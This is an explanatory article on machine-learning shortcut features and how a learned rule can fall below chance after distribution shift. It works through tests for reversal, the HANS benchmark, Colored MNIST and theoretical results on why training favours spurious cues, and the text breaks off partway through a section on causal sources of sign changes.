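# Why learned heuristics can reverse under distribution shift instead of merely weakening

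## What a reversal is and how to show that one has happened

A machine learning model is a program that learns its behaviour from examples. Engineers give it inputs with known answers, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match most of those answers. Ordinary training, or empirical risk minimisation (ERM), minimises the average error over all the examples. Any property of the input that helps predict the answer can help reduce this error. Such a property is a cue, and the way a trained model turns cues into answers is its learned rule, or heuristic.

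Suppose someone trains a model to tell cows from camels in photographs. Cows mostly stand on grass and camels mostly stand on sand, so the background predicts the animal about as well as the animal's shape does, and it is easier to learn. A model that relies on the background will do well on new photographs like these. If the animals are indoors on concrete, the background carries no information, and a model that uses nothing else can only guess. If the cows are on a beach and the camels are in a green paddock, the background is informative again but points to the wrong animal, so the model does worse than chance and gets nearly every photograph wrong.

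The animal's shape is a stable cue because its relation to the right answer stays the same in every setting considered. The background is a shortcut (also called a spurious feature), a cue that predicts the answer in training but whose relation to it can change elsewhere. In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) describe networks trained to recognise pneumonia that relied on metal tokens visible in chest X-rays from different hospitals instead of signs of the disease. They explain that ordinary training takes no account of which cues are spurious. The model will favour a shortcut that is closely correlated with the answer and relatively easy to learn.

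A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model was trained and those in which people use it. After a shift, a learned rule may become less accurate. The rule has weakened if its accuracy falls but stays at or above chance, which is the score of a guesser who ignores the input. It has reversed if its accuracy is reliably below chance because a cue the model relies on now points to the wrong answer. "Reliably" rules out bad luck on a small test, and "because" rules out other reasons a model can score badly.

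In *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021) produced both weakening and reversal with a single task. They trained six image networks to label faces as male or female, with equal numbers of each, so chance was 50%. In one test of weakening, the training faces had only black or blond hair and the test faces had brown or grey. Average accuracy fell from 97.9% to 87.8%. In the test that produced a reversal, hair colour was correlated with gender in the training set, and the test set changed that link. Average accuracy fell from 99.1% to 28.3%, well below chance, with all six networks between 22% and 38%. When the researchers combined the two kinds of change, average accuracy was 67.7%, a large loss but still above chance.

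A simple formula puts such results on one scale. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, use it to compare language models on intact and damaged text:

R = 100 × (score after the change − chance) / (score before the change − chance)

An R of 100 means no loss, 0 means a fall to chance, and a negative value means a score below chance. For the face networks, R is 79 with new hair colours and −44 when the link between hair and gender changes.

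### Four claims that sound alike

People who report that a rule "reversed" may mean any of four things, and evidence for one often does not support the others.

People who say a heuristic reversed may mean that the relation between the cue and the answer changed sign. Counting examples in the data is enough to check this, and no model is needed. For example, 95% of the animals on grass used to be cows, and now 5% are. This change can leave a model that ignores the background unharmed, and can do only modest harm to one that gives more weight to shape than to background.

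People who say a heuristic has reversed may mean that a particular model scores below chance on a particular test. That can happen without any cue changing sign, for example if the grading script has its labels swapped, or if the model always gives the same answer and that answer is rare on the test.

"Reversal" can also describe a group of models in which those that score better in training conditions score worse under the shift. This is called ranking inversion, and it can occur even when every model scores above chance. A separate claim is that a system's goal has become its opposite. A low test score is not enough evidence of this, because an agent can keep the same goal throughout and still do harm when conditions change.

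### The tests, in order

The first step is to establish chance level, because every later step depends on it. With *k* equally common answers, chance is 1/*k*, or 50% for two answers and 33% for three. When some answers are more common than others, chance has no single value, because a guesser who always gives the same answer scores that answer's share of the test. *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in NLP* (He, 2022), a set of slides, describes five models that had learned to recognise paraphrases from pairs of questions. On a harder set, whose pairs share the same words in a different order, they scored between 36% and 43%. Scores below 50% don't establish a reversal here, because a model that answered "paraphrase" every time would score 36% on any set in which 36% of the pairs were paraphrases, without having learned anything backwards. The safest course is to build a test with equal numbers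 of each answer or, failing that, to compute accuracy separately for each answer and average the results.

The next two measures are accuracy and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance, and 0 means the ranking is perfectly inverted.

We could test the model on ten photographs with the backgrounds swapped, five of cows on sand and five of camels on grass. It would give each one a score between 0 and 1 for "cow", and a score above 0.5 would count as answering "cow".

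| Animal | Scores for "cow" | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cows on sand | 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45, 0.80 | 1 of 5 |
| Camels on grass | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70, 0.90 | 2 of 5 |

Accuracy is 3 out of 10, or 30%. To compute AUROC, we compare every cow with every camel, which makes 25 pairs. The cow at 0.30 outscores one camel, the cow at 0.45 outscores two, the cow at 0.80 outscores four, and the other two cows outscore none. The cow scores higher in 7 of the 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.28.

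Accuracy and AUROC can disagree, so it is useful to compute both. Accuracy depends on where the cut-off lies, whereas AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so only an AUROC below 0.5 shows that the ranking is reversed. If all ten scores rose by the same amount until the model called everything a cow, accuracy on this balanced set would move to 50%, but the AUROC would stay at 0.28. The opposite case is more common. A model that ranks well but has a badly placed cut-off can have very low accuracy on an imbalanced test set and still have an AUROC well above 0.5.

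The third step is to invert the model's answers by replacing each score *s* with 1 − *s*. This puts the 18 wrongly ordered pairs in the right order, so the AUROC becomes 18/25, or 0.72, and accuracy rises to 70%. With two possible answers, inverting always raises a figure below one half to above it. The gain is therefore evidence of a reversal only if the check covers the whole test, with both answers present, and the gain appears again on photographs that played no part in the decision to invert. If the model's scores carry no information about the answer, its AUROC on those photographs will be around 0.5 whether or not the scores are inverted. A model whose rule has reversed will reach about 0.72 again after inversion, because its scores still carry information about the answer, with the sign wrong. With three or more answers there is no single way to invert, and even if a model misses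 every item, its mistakes may not be enough to identify the right answers. It is then more practical to test one answer at a time against all the others.

Ten photographs are far too few to prove any of this. With five animals of each kind, a pure guesser would get an AUROC of 0.28 or lower about 15% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval for an accuracy of 3 out of 10 is roughly 7% to 65%. With 1,000 photographs and the same rates, the interval would shrink to between 27% and 33% for accuracy, and to between about 0.25 and 0.31 for AUROC. To support a claim of reversal, the whole confidence interval for the score minus chance must lie below zero. A common way to estimate this interval is the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new test set of the same size at random from the old one, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the score each time. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use 1,000 such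 draws. The method assumes that the items are independent, so a hundred frames from one video of one cow should be treated as closer to one item than to a hundred.

This evidence can show that a model does reliably worse than chance, but not which cue causes the errors. The beach photographs may also have been taken from unusually far away, and the model may classify small animals as camels. A researcher can test the background by changing it and nothing else, for example by cutting the cow out of the beach photograph, pasting it onto grass, and running the model again. If the score for "cow" rises from 0.15 to 0.90, the background caused the error.

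*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text. It is tested mainly on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) implies another (the hypothesis), contradicts it, or does neither. A language model first proposes surface patterns that might be shortcuts, each written as a small piece of code that returns true or false for a sentence pair. A statistical filter keeps the patterns associated with a particular answer in the training data. Another language model then rewrites sentence pairs to remove the pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences. The code confirms the removal, and a model from a different family checks the meaning. Finally, the researchers compare the classifier's probability for the associated answer before and after each edit, with a paired significance test and a 95% interval.

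Their results show that a strong correlation in the data, even one that later changes sign, does not establish that a given model has a rule to reverse. One pattern, an "always" or "every" in the premise with a "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, raised the odds of its associated answer tenfold in the training data, yet neither of the two classifiers they tested depended on it. Of the ten patterns that passed the statistical filter, the classifier BERT used nine and its successor RoBERTa used six. The edits are imperfect, and an audit of 100 found that 94 had kept the right answer. An edit can also disturb other properties of the sentence, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what the pattern itself contributes.

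### A false positive: the HANS test

The most common mistake is to confuse a one-sided bias with a reversal, and a well-known test of language inference shows how easily this happens. In 2019 the standard training set for the task was MNLI, about 393,000 sentence pairs written by crowdworkers. Models scored well on it, but in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) suspected that the models relied on three shortcuts. Under the lexical overlap heuristic, a premise implies any hypothesis built from its words. Under the subsequence heuristic, it implies any unbroken run of its words, and under the constituent heuristic, any complete grammatical unit within it. These shortcuts usually give the right answer in MNLI. Among the pairs with full word overlap, 2,158 supported the lexical overlap heuristic and 261 contradicted it, so it was right 89% of the time.

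McCoy and colleagues built HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) to contain many pairs on which the heuristics fail. For each of the three heuristics, they wrote five sentence templates where it gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. They generated 1,000 pairs from each template, for a total of 30,000, half of them entailments and half not. For example, "The doctor was paid by the actor" does not imply "The doctor paid the actor", although every word of the second sentence occurs in the first. They chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in either order, so that a model could not rely on plausibility alone. They also used only verbs that appear in MNLI at least 50 times in each grammatical pattern the test required.

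They trained four models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. One was BERT, then the state of the art. The other three were older designs that treat a sentence as an unordered bag of words (Decomposable Attention), a sequence (ESIM) or a parse tree (SPINN). In the table below, each triple gives the percentage accuracy on lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent items, in that order. The last column is the plain average of all six parts, which are equal in size.

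| Model | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment | HANS, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 99 / 100 / 97 | 1 / 2 / 3 | 50 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98 / 100 / 99 | 1 / 2 / 1 | 50 |
| SPINN | 67 | 96 / 96 / 93 | 2 / 6 / 11 | 51 |
| BERT | 84 | 95 / 99 / 98 | 16 / 4 / 16 | 55 |

The paper describes the models as "substantially below chance" on the dataset, but this is true only of the non-entailment half. People have often repeated the near-zero figures as if the models had learned inference backwards. A program that always answered "entailment" would score 100% on the entailment half, 0% on the other and 50% overall, and three of the four models are almost indistinguishable from it. Inverting BERT's answers would raise its score on the non-entailment items from 12% to 88%, but would lower its score on the entailment items from 97% to 3% and its overall score from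 55% to 45%. The AUROC of its yes-or-no answers alone is the average of its accuracies on the two halves, 0.55, so this is not a reversal by any of the tests above.

HANS also could not have caught a reversal of the overlap cue, because every pair in it has complete overlap. A cue that never varies cannot correlate with anything, so a test for reversal would also need entailments with little overlap. Between MNLI and HANS, the overlap rule went from being right 89% of the time to being right half the time, which means it weakened to chance. HANS does give good evidence for the claim its makers cared about most, that the models relied on overlap. The 95 crowdworkers who took a sample of the test averaged 76%, and their accuracy was nearly the same on entailments (75%) as on non-entailments (77%), so human difficulty with the sentences does not explain the models' lopsided errors.

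The size of that imbalance also depends on the test. The slides by He compare HANS with ordinary MNLI pairs that have the same high overlap. A BERT model that got 12.9% of the non-entailments right on HANS got 82.5% right on the ordinary pairs. So some of its failure on HANS must come from sentence constructions it had rarely seen, not from overlap alone.

In *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, Min, Yang and Wein (2025) trained BERT afresh and found that it still averaged only 52% on HANS over ten runs, answering "entailment" on 94.7% of the items. When they also supplied a formal representation of each sentence's meaning as text, accuracy fell to 47%. A score three points below 50% is weak evidence of a reversal, because the 30,000 items come from 30 templates and the effective sample is much smaller. If the items were independent, the confidence interval would be only about half a point either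 way.

Larger and better-trained models do much better. RoBERTa reaches 74.5% in Ravuru and Srivastava's tests, and GPT-4o, released in 2024, reached 82% in Min and colleagues' tests without any worked examples in its instructions. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) tested six Llama and Mistral models that had not been further trained as assistants. They did poorly on HANS when given only the question, and markedly better after even one worked example. Small models still do poorly. Gemma 3 1B, one of Google's smallest, scores 52.3% in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026). Non-entailment items also remain difficult. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama model and a Qwen model, both tuned on a small part of MNLI, got 39.2% and 45.1% of these items right. A training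 method designed to discourage shallow rules raised those figures to 47.5% and 50.3%.

Models can also favor one answer on datasets other than HANS. When Talman and Chatzikyriakidis deleted all the nouns from MNLI pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the same answer to 87% of them, compared with 52% for intact text. Judged by raw accuracy, it seemed to keep only 22% of its above-chance performance. The researchers then removed any constant preference by subtracting each answer's average score over all the items from its score on each item, and took the highest remaining score as the model's choice. This correction doesn't use the right answers. It raised the figure to 49%, so the preference for one answer had hidden about a third of the ability that had seemed lost.

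## Calculating when a trained rule will do worse than chance

Showing that a rule has reversed requires the trained model and a test set from the new conditions, but predicting a reversal requires only knowing how often each cue agreed with the right answer in training and how often it will agree after the shift. *Separating Shortcut Transition from Cross-Family OOD Failure in a Minimal Model* (Li, 2026) works out the prediction exactly for a model with two cues. The calculation is short enough to do by hand, and its results come close to real networks' scores on an image task designed to produce a reversal.

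### Two cues and a threshold

Let the right answer Y be +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, with both equally common. The model sees two cues, which also take the values +1 and −1. The stable cue Z is the animal's shape, and the shortcut S is the background, with +1 for grass and −1 for sand. Either cue can be wrong. Li writes the chance that each one agrees with the right answer as

P(Z = Y) = (1 + γ)/2  and  P(S = Y) = (1 + ρ)/2

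Here γ and ρ are correlations between a cue and the answer. A correlation of 1 means the cue is always right, 0 means it is no better than a coin toss, and −1 means it is always wrong. Z is stable because γ is the same in every setting, while ρ can vary between settings. Li also assumes that whether the shape is misleading in a given photograph is independent of whether the background is.

The model answers with the sign of the score w_Z × Z + w_S × S. If both weights are positive, the model gives the shared answer when the cues agree and follows the cue with the larger weight when they disagree. It therefore always goes by the shape (the stable rule) or always goes by the background (the shortcut rule). A background weight slightly above the shape weight produces the same answers as one a hundred times larger. The stable rule has an error rate of (1 − γ)/2 in every setting, while the shortcut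 rule's error rate, (1 − ρ)/2, depends on the setting.

If training minimised the number of errors, it would produce the shortcut rule whenever the average ρ in the training data was greater than γ. In practice, training minimises a smooth loss. Li uses the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−t)), where *t* is the score multiplied by the right answer. This loss is large when the model is confidently wrong and close to zero when it is confidently right. Li adds a ridge penalty, which grows with the squares of the weights and keeps them finite. The same threshold applies to this training, and a table of the training examples helps to explain why. In Li's worked case, γ is 0.55 and the average training ρ is 0.80, so the shape is right in 77.5% of the photographs and the background in 90%.

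| | Background right | Background wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Shape right | 69.75% | 7.75% |
| Shape wrong | 20.25% | 2.25% |

Now exchange the two weights. In the 72% of photographs where the cues are both right or both wrong, the score doesn't change, so the loss doesn't either. The ridge penalty also stays the same. Only the photographs where the cues conflict make a difference, and for these the algebra reduces to

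loss(w_Z, w_S) − loss(w_S, w_Z) = ½ (average training ρ − γ) × (w_Z − w_S)

The factor in front is the gap between the two conflict cells, 20.25% − 7.75% = 12.5%. When the average ρ is above γ, any model that gives the shape the larger weight has a higher loss than the same model with its weights swapped, so it cannot minimize the loss. Li's full proof also rules out a tie and shows that the boundary is exactly where the average training ρ equals γ, however strong the ridge penalty is.

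More data of the same kind does not help the learner avoid the shortcut. Li considers a learner that counts each rule's errors on *n* training examples and picks the rule with fewer. It picks the shortcut with probability at least 1 − exp(−*n*Δ²/8), where Δ is the amount by which ρ exceeds γ. With Δ at 0.25, this lower bound is 54% for 100 examples, 95% for 384 and 99% for 600.

### The same rule under different shifts

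Once training has settled on the shortcut rule, the rule's error rate in a new setting is (1 − ρ_test)/2. Li tested the worked case with ρ at 0.70 and at −0.30. The row for 0.20 below is an extra case between them.

| Setting | ρ | Background right | Error, shortcut rule | Error, stable rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.80 | 90% | 0.10 | 0.225 |
| Mild shift | 0.70 | 85% | 0.15 | 0.225 |
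| Larger shift | 0.20 | 60% | 0.40 | 0.225 |
| Sign change | −0.30 | 35% | 0.65 | 0.225 |

The model is the same in all four rows. Each drop of 0.10 in ρ lowers accuracy by five percentage points, whether ρ is positive or negative, so weakening and reversal lie on one straight line. Training determines whether the model follows that line or the flat line of the stable rule, and conditions after the shift determine how far its accuracy falls. On the R scale, where 100 means no loss and 0 means a fall to chance, the shortcut rule scores 100 × ρ_test/ρ_train. It scores 88 for the mild shift, 25 for the larger one and −38 for the sign change, so R is negative exactly when the cue has changed sign.

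Under the mild shift, the shortcut rule still makes fewer errors than the stable rule, so a developer who tested the model only on slightly unusual photographs would find that relying on the background worked better. The shortcut rule does worse than the stable rule when ρ_test is below γ (0.55 here), and worse than chance when ρ_test is below zero. A developer can't tell from the training data whether ρ_test will fall below either threshold.

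Li also simulated the worked case, with training sets of 20 to 600 examples and 1,400 repetitions at each size. Li tested the same trained models at two values of ρ_test. Their average error moved toward the predicted failure when ρ_test was −0.30 and stayed below that of the stable rule when it was 0.70. The simulated data came from the same model that the algebra describes, so the results confirm the algebra but provide little evidence about real networks.

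### Checking the formula on Colored MNIST

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) designed a task on which ordinary training would fail. They used it to test invariant training, which penalises reliance on cues whose relation to the answer varies between training settings. They took MNIST, a standard collection of grayscale images of handwritten digits, and gave the digits 0 to 4 one label and 5 to 9 the other. They then flipped each label with a probability of 25% and coloured each image red or green to match its final label. Finally, they swapped the colour in a random 20% of the images in one training setting, 10% in the other and 90% in the test setting.

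All the quantities in Li's formula are therefore known. The digit agrees with the label 75% of the time, so γ is 0.50. The colour agrees 80% of the time in one training setting and 90% in the other, so ρ is 0.60 and 0.80, which average 0.70. At test the colour agrees 10% of the time, so ρ is −0.80. Since the average ρ in training is higher than γ, a model trained in the ordinary way should learn the colour rule and score 85% in training and 10% at test.

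Arjovsky and colleagues' network averaged 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% at test over ten runs, where chance is 50%. The same kind of network could learn the digits, since it scored 73.0% at test when trained on uncoloured images, close to the 75% that a perfect reader of digits would get. Going by colour raised the best possible training score from 75% to 85% and lowered the expected test score from 75% to 10%.

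Both reported figures are slightly above the prediction, probably for different reasons. On new images from the training settings, no rule based on digit and colour can average more than 85%, because colour is right more often than the digit and their errors are independent. The extra 2.4 points in training most likely come from memorising training images, including some with flipped labels.

The 7-point gap at test means the network did not follow colour on every image. Digit and colour point to different labels in 70% of the test images. If the network followed the digit in 11% of those conflicts, it would score about 17%. It would also score about 17% if it departed from the colour rule at random on 9% of all images, for instance because memorised details interfered. The score fits both explanations, so it is weak evidence that the network learned anything about digits. Either way, the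 rule has reversed, and the formula correctly predicted the direction of the effect and most of its size.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020) provides a broader check with the same three settings. They trained networks on each pair of settings and tested them on the remaining one. Li's formula gives a separate prediction for each test setting.

| Colour agreement in the test setting | Average training ρ | Predicted rule | Predicted accuracy | Accuracy with ordinary training |
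|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | −0.10 | Digit | 75% | 72.7% |
| 80% | 0 | Digit | 75% | 73.2% |
| 10% | 0.70 | Colour | 10% | 10.0% |

In the first two rows, the training data include the setting where colour is usually wrong, which cancels out the setting where it is usually right. Colour therefore has almost no predictive value on average, and ordinary training produces networks that rely on the digit instead. The networks failed only in the last row, the only one where colour has a correlation above 0.50.

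The match in the last row may be exact partly because of how the researchers chose their networks. They trained networks with 20 random combinations of options, such as the learning rate, and kept the one that scored best on unused images from the training settings. The best possible rule in those settings is always to follow colour, so this common way of choosing a model favours the one that will reverse most completely. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz instead chose using images from the test setting, accuracy rose to 30.0%, still far below chance. A developer who has to choose before the shift would not have those images.

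### Predicting the score of a network that uses both cues

The networks that scored 17% and 30% followed colour on most images but not all, as many real networks do with their shortcuts. A more general formula covers them. Let *a* be the model's accuracy on examples where the shortcut agrees with the right answer, and *b* its accuracy on examples where the shortcut disagrees. If the shortcut agrees in a share *q* of the new examples and nothing else changes, then

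accuracy = *q* × *a* + (1 − *q*) × *b*

For a rule that uses only the shortcut, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which gives Li's result. For a rule that ignores the shortcut, *a* and *b* are equal, so *q* doesn't affect accuracy. For a rule between these two, if there are two equally common answers and *b* is below 50%, accuracy falls below chance when *q* is less than (0.5 − *b*)/(*a* − *b*).

Suppose a model gets 95% of cows and camels right on their usual backgrounds and 30% right on swapped ones. It would do worse than chance only if the background matched the animal in fewer than 0.20/0.65, or about 31%, of the new photographs. If the background matched in half of them, the model would score 62.5%, which is less accurate than before but still better than chance. A model that got 60% right on swapped backgrounds could not reverse through any change in *q*, because it would still score 60% even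 if every background were wrong.

The most useful number to measure is *b*, but it is also the hardest to measure well, because training data with a strong shortcut contain few counterexamples. With 100 photographs on swapped backgrounds and a measured *b* of 30%, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 21% to 40%. A developer can make more counterexamples by editing backgrounds. The prediction also fails if the shift changes something else, such as the lighting, because *a* and *b* will then change too.

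### When the stable cue is perfect

The networks relied on colour in Colored MNIST because it was the more accurate cue. Greater accuracy doesn't explain why a model would rely on the background to tell cows from camels, since a model that used only the animal's shape could be right every time.

Li proves that a perfect stable cue prevents errors in the two-cue model. If γ is 1 and the average training ρ is between 0 and 1, training with the logistic loss and the ridge penalty ends with 0 < w_S < w_Z. The shortcut gets some weight, but less than the stable cue, so the model answers correctly in every setting, even one where the background is always wrong.

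The shortcut gets weight because the logistic loss continues to fall as the model becomes more confident, even when its answers are already right. Adding some weight to the background raises the margin, meaning the score in favour of the right answer, on the many photographs where the background agrees with the shape, and lowers it on the few where it doesn't. With a background that is right 90% of the time in training and a fairly light ridge penalty (0.1 times half the sum of the squared weights), the best weights are about 1.36 for the shape and 0.69 for the background. The model then gives a cow on grass a score of 2.05, or an 89% probability of being a cow, and a cow on sand a score of 0.67, or 66%. Both answers are right, but the margin on sand is only a third as large.

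In the two-cue model this loss of margin is harmless, because the shape cue is always +1 or −1 and nothing else can change the prediction. The shape cue varies more in real photographs. A cow seen from behind in fog gives a network much weaker shape evidence than a cow in profile, and a shortcut with a modest weight may be enough to outweigh it.

Earlier explanations of why models rely on shortcuts assumed either that the stable cue was imperfect, as on Colored MNIST, or that it was harder to learn than a shortcut that was always right in training. In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) removed both assumptions. In the tasks they call easy to learn, a linear model can predict the answer perfectly from the stable features, and the shortcut takes only two values and is sometimes wrong even in training. Once the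 answer is known, the shortcut gives no further information about the stable features.

They began with a case almost identical to Li's, where one stable cue and one shortcut give four possible points. They fitted a max-margin classifier, the model with the smallest weights that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. When a linear model can separate the classes, gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, approaches this classifier after very long training. On the four points, the classifier put no weight on the shortcut, which is consistent with Li's theorem.

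The result changed when they replaced the single stable cue with images of digits. They turned each MNIST image into 50,000 numerical features, enough for a linear model to separate the two classes perfectly, and added a shortcut with two values. During testing, the shortcut was always wrong. As they raised its agreement with the label in training from 50% toward 100%, the classifier's test accuracy fell steadily. They trace this kind of failure to two properties of the training data, which they call geometric skew and statistical skew.

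### Geometric skew

A max-margin classifier needs larger weights to fit more images. Nagarajan and colleagues found this on MNIST and CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. They suspect, but do not prove, that this happens because larger samples contain more of the rare, difficult images.

Suppose a training set has 1,000 photographs, 950 with the usual background and 50 with a swapped one. A classifier could use shape alone, but it would then need shape weights large enough to fit all 1,000. If it also used the background to help fit the 950, it would need the shape weights mainly for the 50 exceptions. Fitting those takes much smaller weights, even though the weights must also outweigh the misleading background. The second solution has smaller weights overall, so the max-margin classifier uses it.

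The size of the effect depends on a ratio *r*. Its numerator is the size of the weights needed to fit the exceptions using stable features alone, and its denominator is the size needed to fit the whole training set in the same way. For a shortcut with values of +1 and −1, and leaving out some small correction terms, the shortcut's weight satisfies

1 − 2√*r* ≤ w_S ≤ 1/*r* − 1

The shortcut's weight is at least 0.6 when exceptions are rare and *r* is 0.04, and at most 0.11 when they are common and *r* is 0.9. The lower limit is informative only when *r* is below 0.25. These limits are meant to show the direction of the effect, not exact values.

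A shortcut with value *x* and weight *w* adds |*w* × *x*| to the margin when it points the right way and subtracts the same amount when it points the wrong way. Flipping it from right to wrong therefore lowers the margin by 2|*w* × *x*|. With a weight of 0.6 and a value of 1 or −1, the drop is 1.2. A photograph with a margin of 1 falls to −0.2 and is misclassified, while one with a margin of 3 falls to 1.8 and is still classified correctly. A correct answer becomes wrong when the shortcut supplied more than half of its margin.

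If the shortcut is wrong on every test photograph and there are two equally common answers, the model as a whole falls below chance only if the shortcut had supplied more than half the margin on more than half of the photographs. If it did so on a smaller share of the photographs, the model's accuracy weakens but doesn't reverse.

The best-known image result from Nagarajan and colleagues is an example of weakening. They drew coloured lines across CIFAR10 photographs, with a different pattern for each of the ten classes. In training, half of the photographs had the pattern of their own class and the rest had one of the other patterns, chosen at random. When this correlation changed at test, a ResNet, a common type of image network, lost roughly 10 percentage points of accuracy or more. Such networks usually classify most CIFAR10 photographs correctly, so a loss of this size leaves them far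 above the 10% expected by chance.

In another experiment, they tinted photographs of cats and dogs bluish or greenish regardless of the animal, and a cue still changed sign. Only 0.1% of the training photographs (about 20) were greenish, but all the test photographs were. Accuracy fell by roughly 20 points or more. They attribute the drop to the difference between the blue and green channels. Subtracting green from blue leaves a copy of the picture in a bluish photograph and a negative of that copy in a greenish one, so any weight the network gave to this difference would count in the wrong direction at test. The loss was smaller when 10% of the training photographs were greenish.

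### Statistical skew

Real training stops after a limited time, so a model can still rely on a shortcut that the max-margin classifier would ignore. In the earlier four-point case, suppose the shortcut agrees with the answer in a share *p* of the training examples. Before training, the model has no preference, so every example has about the same influence on the first update. That update increases the weight of the stable cue, which is always right, and changes the shortcut's weight by 2*p* − 1 times as much. This multiplier is the same quantity as Li's ρ. If the shortcut is right 90% of the time, its weight increases 80% as much as the stable cue's.

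Later updates should correct this, but they get smaller as the loss falls. Nagarajan and colleagues prove that the shortcut's share of the score shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(*t*), where *t* is the training time, and more slowly for stronger shortcuts. For a shortcut that is right 90% of the time, one version of their equations gives a ratio of shortcut weight to stable weight of 0.26 at time 100, 0.13 at time 10,000 and 0.08 at time 1,000,000. This version uses an exponential loss, which behaves much like the logistic one.

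On the four points, the ratio stays below 1, so the model makes no errors as long as the shortcut keeps its usual size. The remaining weight can cause errors if the shortcut is stronger at test time than in training, or if the stable features are weak.

To separate this effect from geometric skew, the researchers made two copies of an image set and added a shortcut that was right in one copy and wrong in the other. They trained one network on this balanced set and another on a version in which they duplicated the first copy until it outnumbered the second ten to one. Duplicating images does not change the weights a max-margin classifier needs, so any difference between the networks must come from the proportions. In experiments with a simple network on MNIST and a ResNet on CIFAR10, the network trained on the unbalanced set was more vulnerable to changes in the shortcut.

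### When the stable cue takes longer to learn

In all these cases, the stable cue was available from the start. Often, though, a network has to construct the stable cue by combining inputs that predict little on their own, while it can read the shortcut from a single input. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that this difference can be enough to cause a complete reversal.

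Each example in their data has *d* inputs, each +1 or −1. The right answer is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the first two, which is +1 if they differ and −1 if they match. Either one alone agrees with the answer exactly half the time. The third input is a shortcut that agrees with the answer except in a small share λ of the training examples, and the other inputs are noise. The researchers analyse a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights after each small batch of examples.

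At the start of training, the weights on the shortcut and on the XOR pattern both grow exponentially, but the shortcut also gets a direct push from its correlation with the answer. The corresponding push for the XOR pattern is smaller by a factor of roughly the square root of *d*, or about 100 with 10,000 inputs. The weights on the shortcut soon become much larger, and the network answers the majority of examples correctly and confidently. The loss on those examples is then close to zero, so they have little further effect on the weights. The network would otherwise have learned the XOR pattern from them, and the exceptions are too few to replace them.

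If λ is much smaller than 1/log(*d*), accuracy on examples where the shortcut is right approaches 100% as *d* grows, and accuracy on the exceptions approaches 0%. This happens even with about as much training data as the network would need to learn XOR if there were no shortcut. The network's wrong predictions have about the same confidence as its right ones.

Li's comparison of γ with the average training ρ would wrongly predict that this network is safe, because the XOR cue is perfect and the shortcut is not. The comparison ignores how quickly the network can learn each cue. The result does support the other half of Li's calculation. Once the network has adopted the shortcut, its accuracy in a new setting is the share of examples where the shortcut is right, (1 + ρ_test)/2. To judge whether a reversal is possible, it is therefore safer to measure what a model does on counterexamples than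 to infer it from how accurate the cues are.

The theorem describes an extreme case in which the share of exceptions shrinks toward zero as the number of inputs grows. LaBonte and Muthukumar studied a fixed share using simulations with 100 inputs and a simplified calculation for a single neuron. The network still relies entirely on the shortcut early in training, but if exceptions are common enough, the shortcut's weight stops growing and then shrinks. In the simulations, several neurons began to learn the XOR pattern at around step 500. The network eventually classified both groups perfectly, while keeping the shortcut in a separate set of neurons.

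In the single-neuron calculation, once the shortcut's weight has levelled off, the XOR weight grows at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × log((1 − λ)/λ). This is about 0.40 when exceptions make up 10% of the training data, 0.09 at 1%, and 0.014 at 0.1%. When exceptions are rare, a network could therefore spend most of a training run in a state where a sign change would reverse its answers, and stopping the run early would leave it there.

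## Finding out what makes a cue change sign

The training data do not show how often a shortcut will agree with the right answer after a shift, but knowing why the cue and the answer go together makes this easier to estimate. A link that depends on one hospital's labelling habits can flip when the model moves to another hospital, whereas a link that depends on anatomy probably won't.

*Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations* (Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues, 2021) gives a causal framework for such questions. It assumes that the basic causal relations stay the same everywhere. For example, a reviewer's opinion of a film always shapes the wording of the review, never the reverse. The framework lets the correlation change between two things that do not cause each other. Such a correlation can come from a common cause or from how the data were selected. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*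 (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) adds a third process, in which the answer itself produces the cue.

### How each link can flip

If the answer produces the cue, the link between them lasts only as long as the process that makes the cue. In Colored MNIST, each digit's colour depends on its label. Similarly, a hospital might put red stickers on the scans of patients whom doctors have already diagnosed with pneumonia, and a model trained on those scans could learn to look for the sticker. If a second hospital puts red stickers on the scans that doctors have cleared, the cue changes sign, although the disease looks the same.

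A common cause links a cue to the label less directly. Veitch and colleagues describe a model that uses the text of a product review to predict whether shoppers will mark it as helpful. People who review books may be more positive than people who review clothing, and book buyers may also be more likely to mark reviews as helpful. Positive wording then predicts helpfulness across the whole site, even if it has no effect on the votes within either category.

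One might expect this correlation to flip when the mix of products changes, but with only two categories it can't. If *u* is the share of reviews that are about books, then

covariance of tone and helpfulness = *u*(1 − *u*) × (difference in tone) × (difference in helpfulness)

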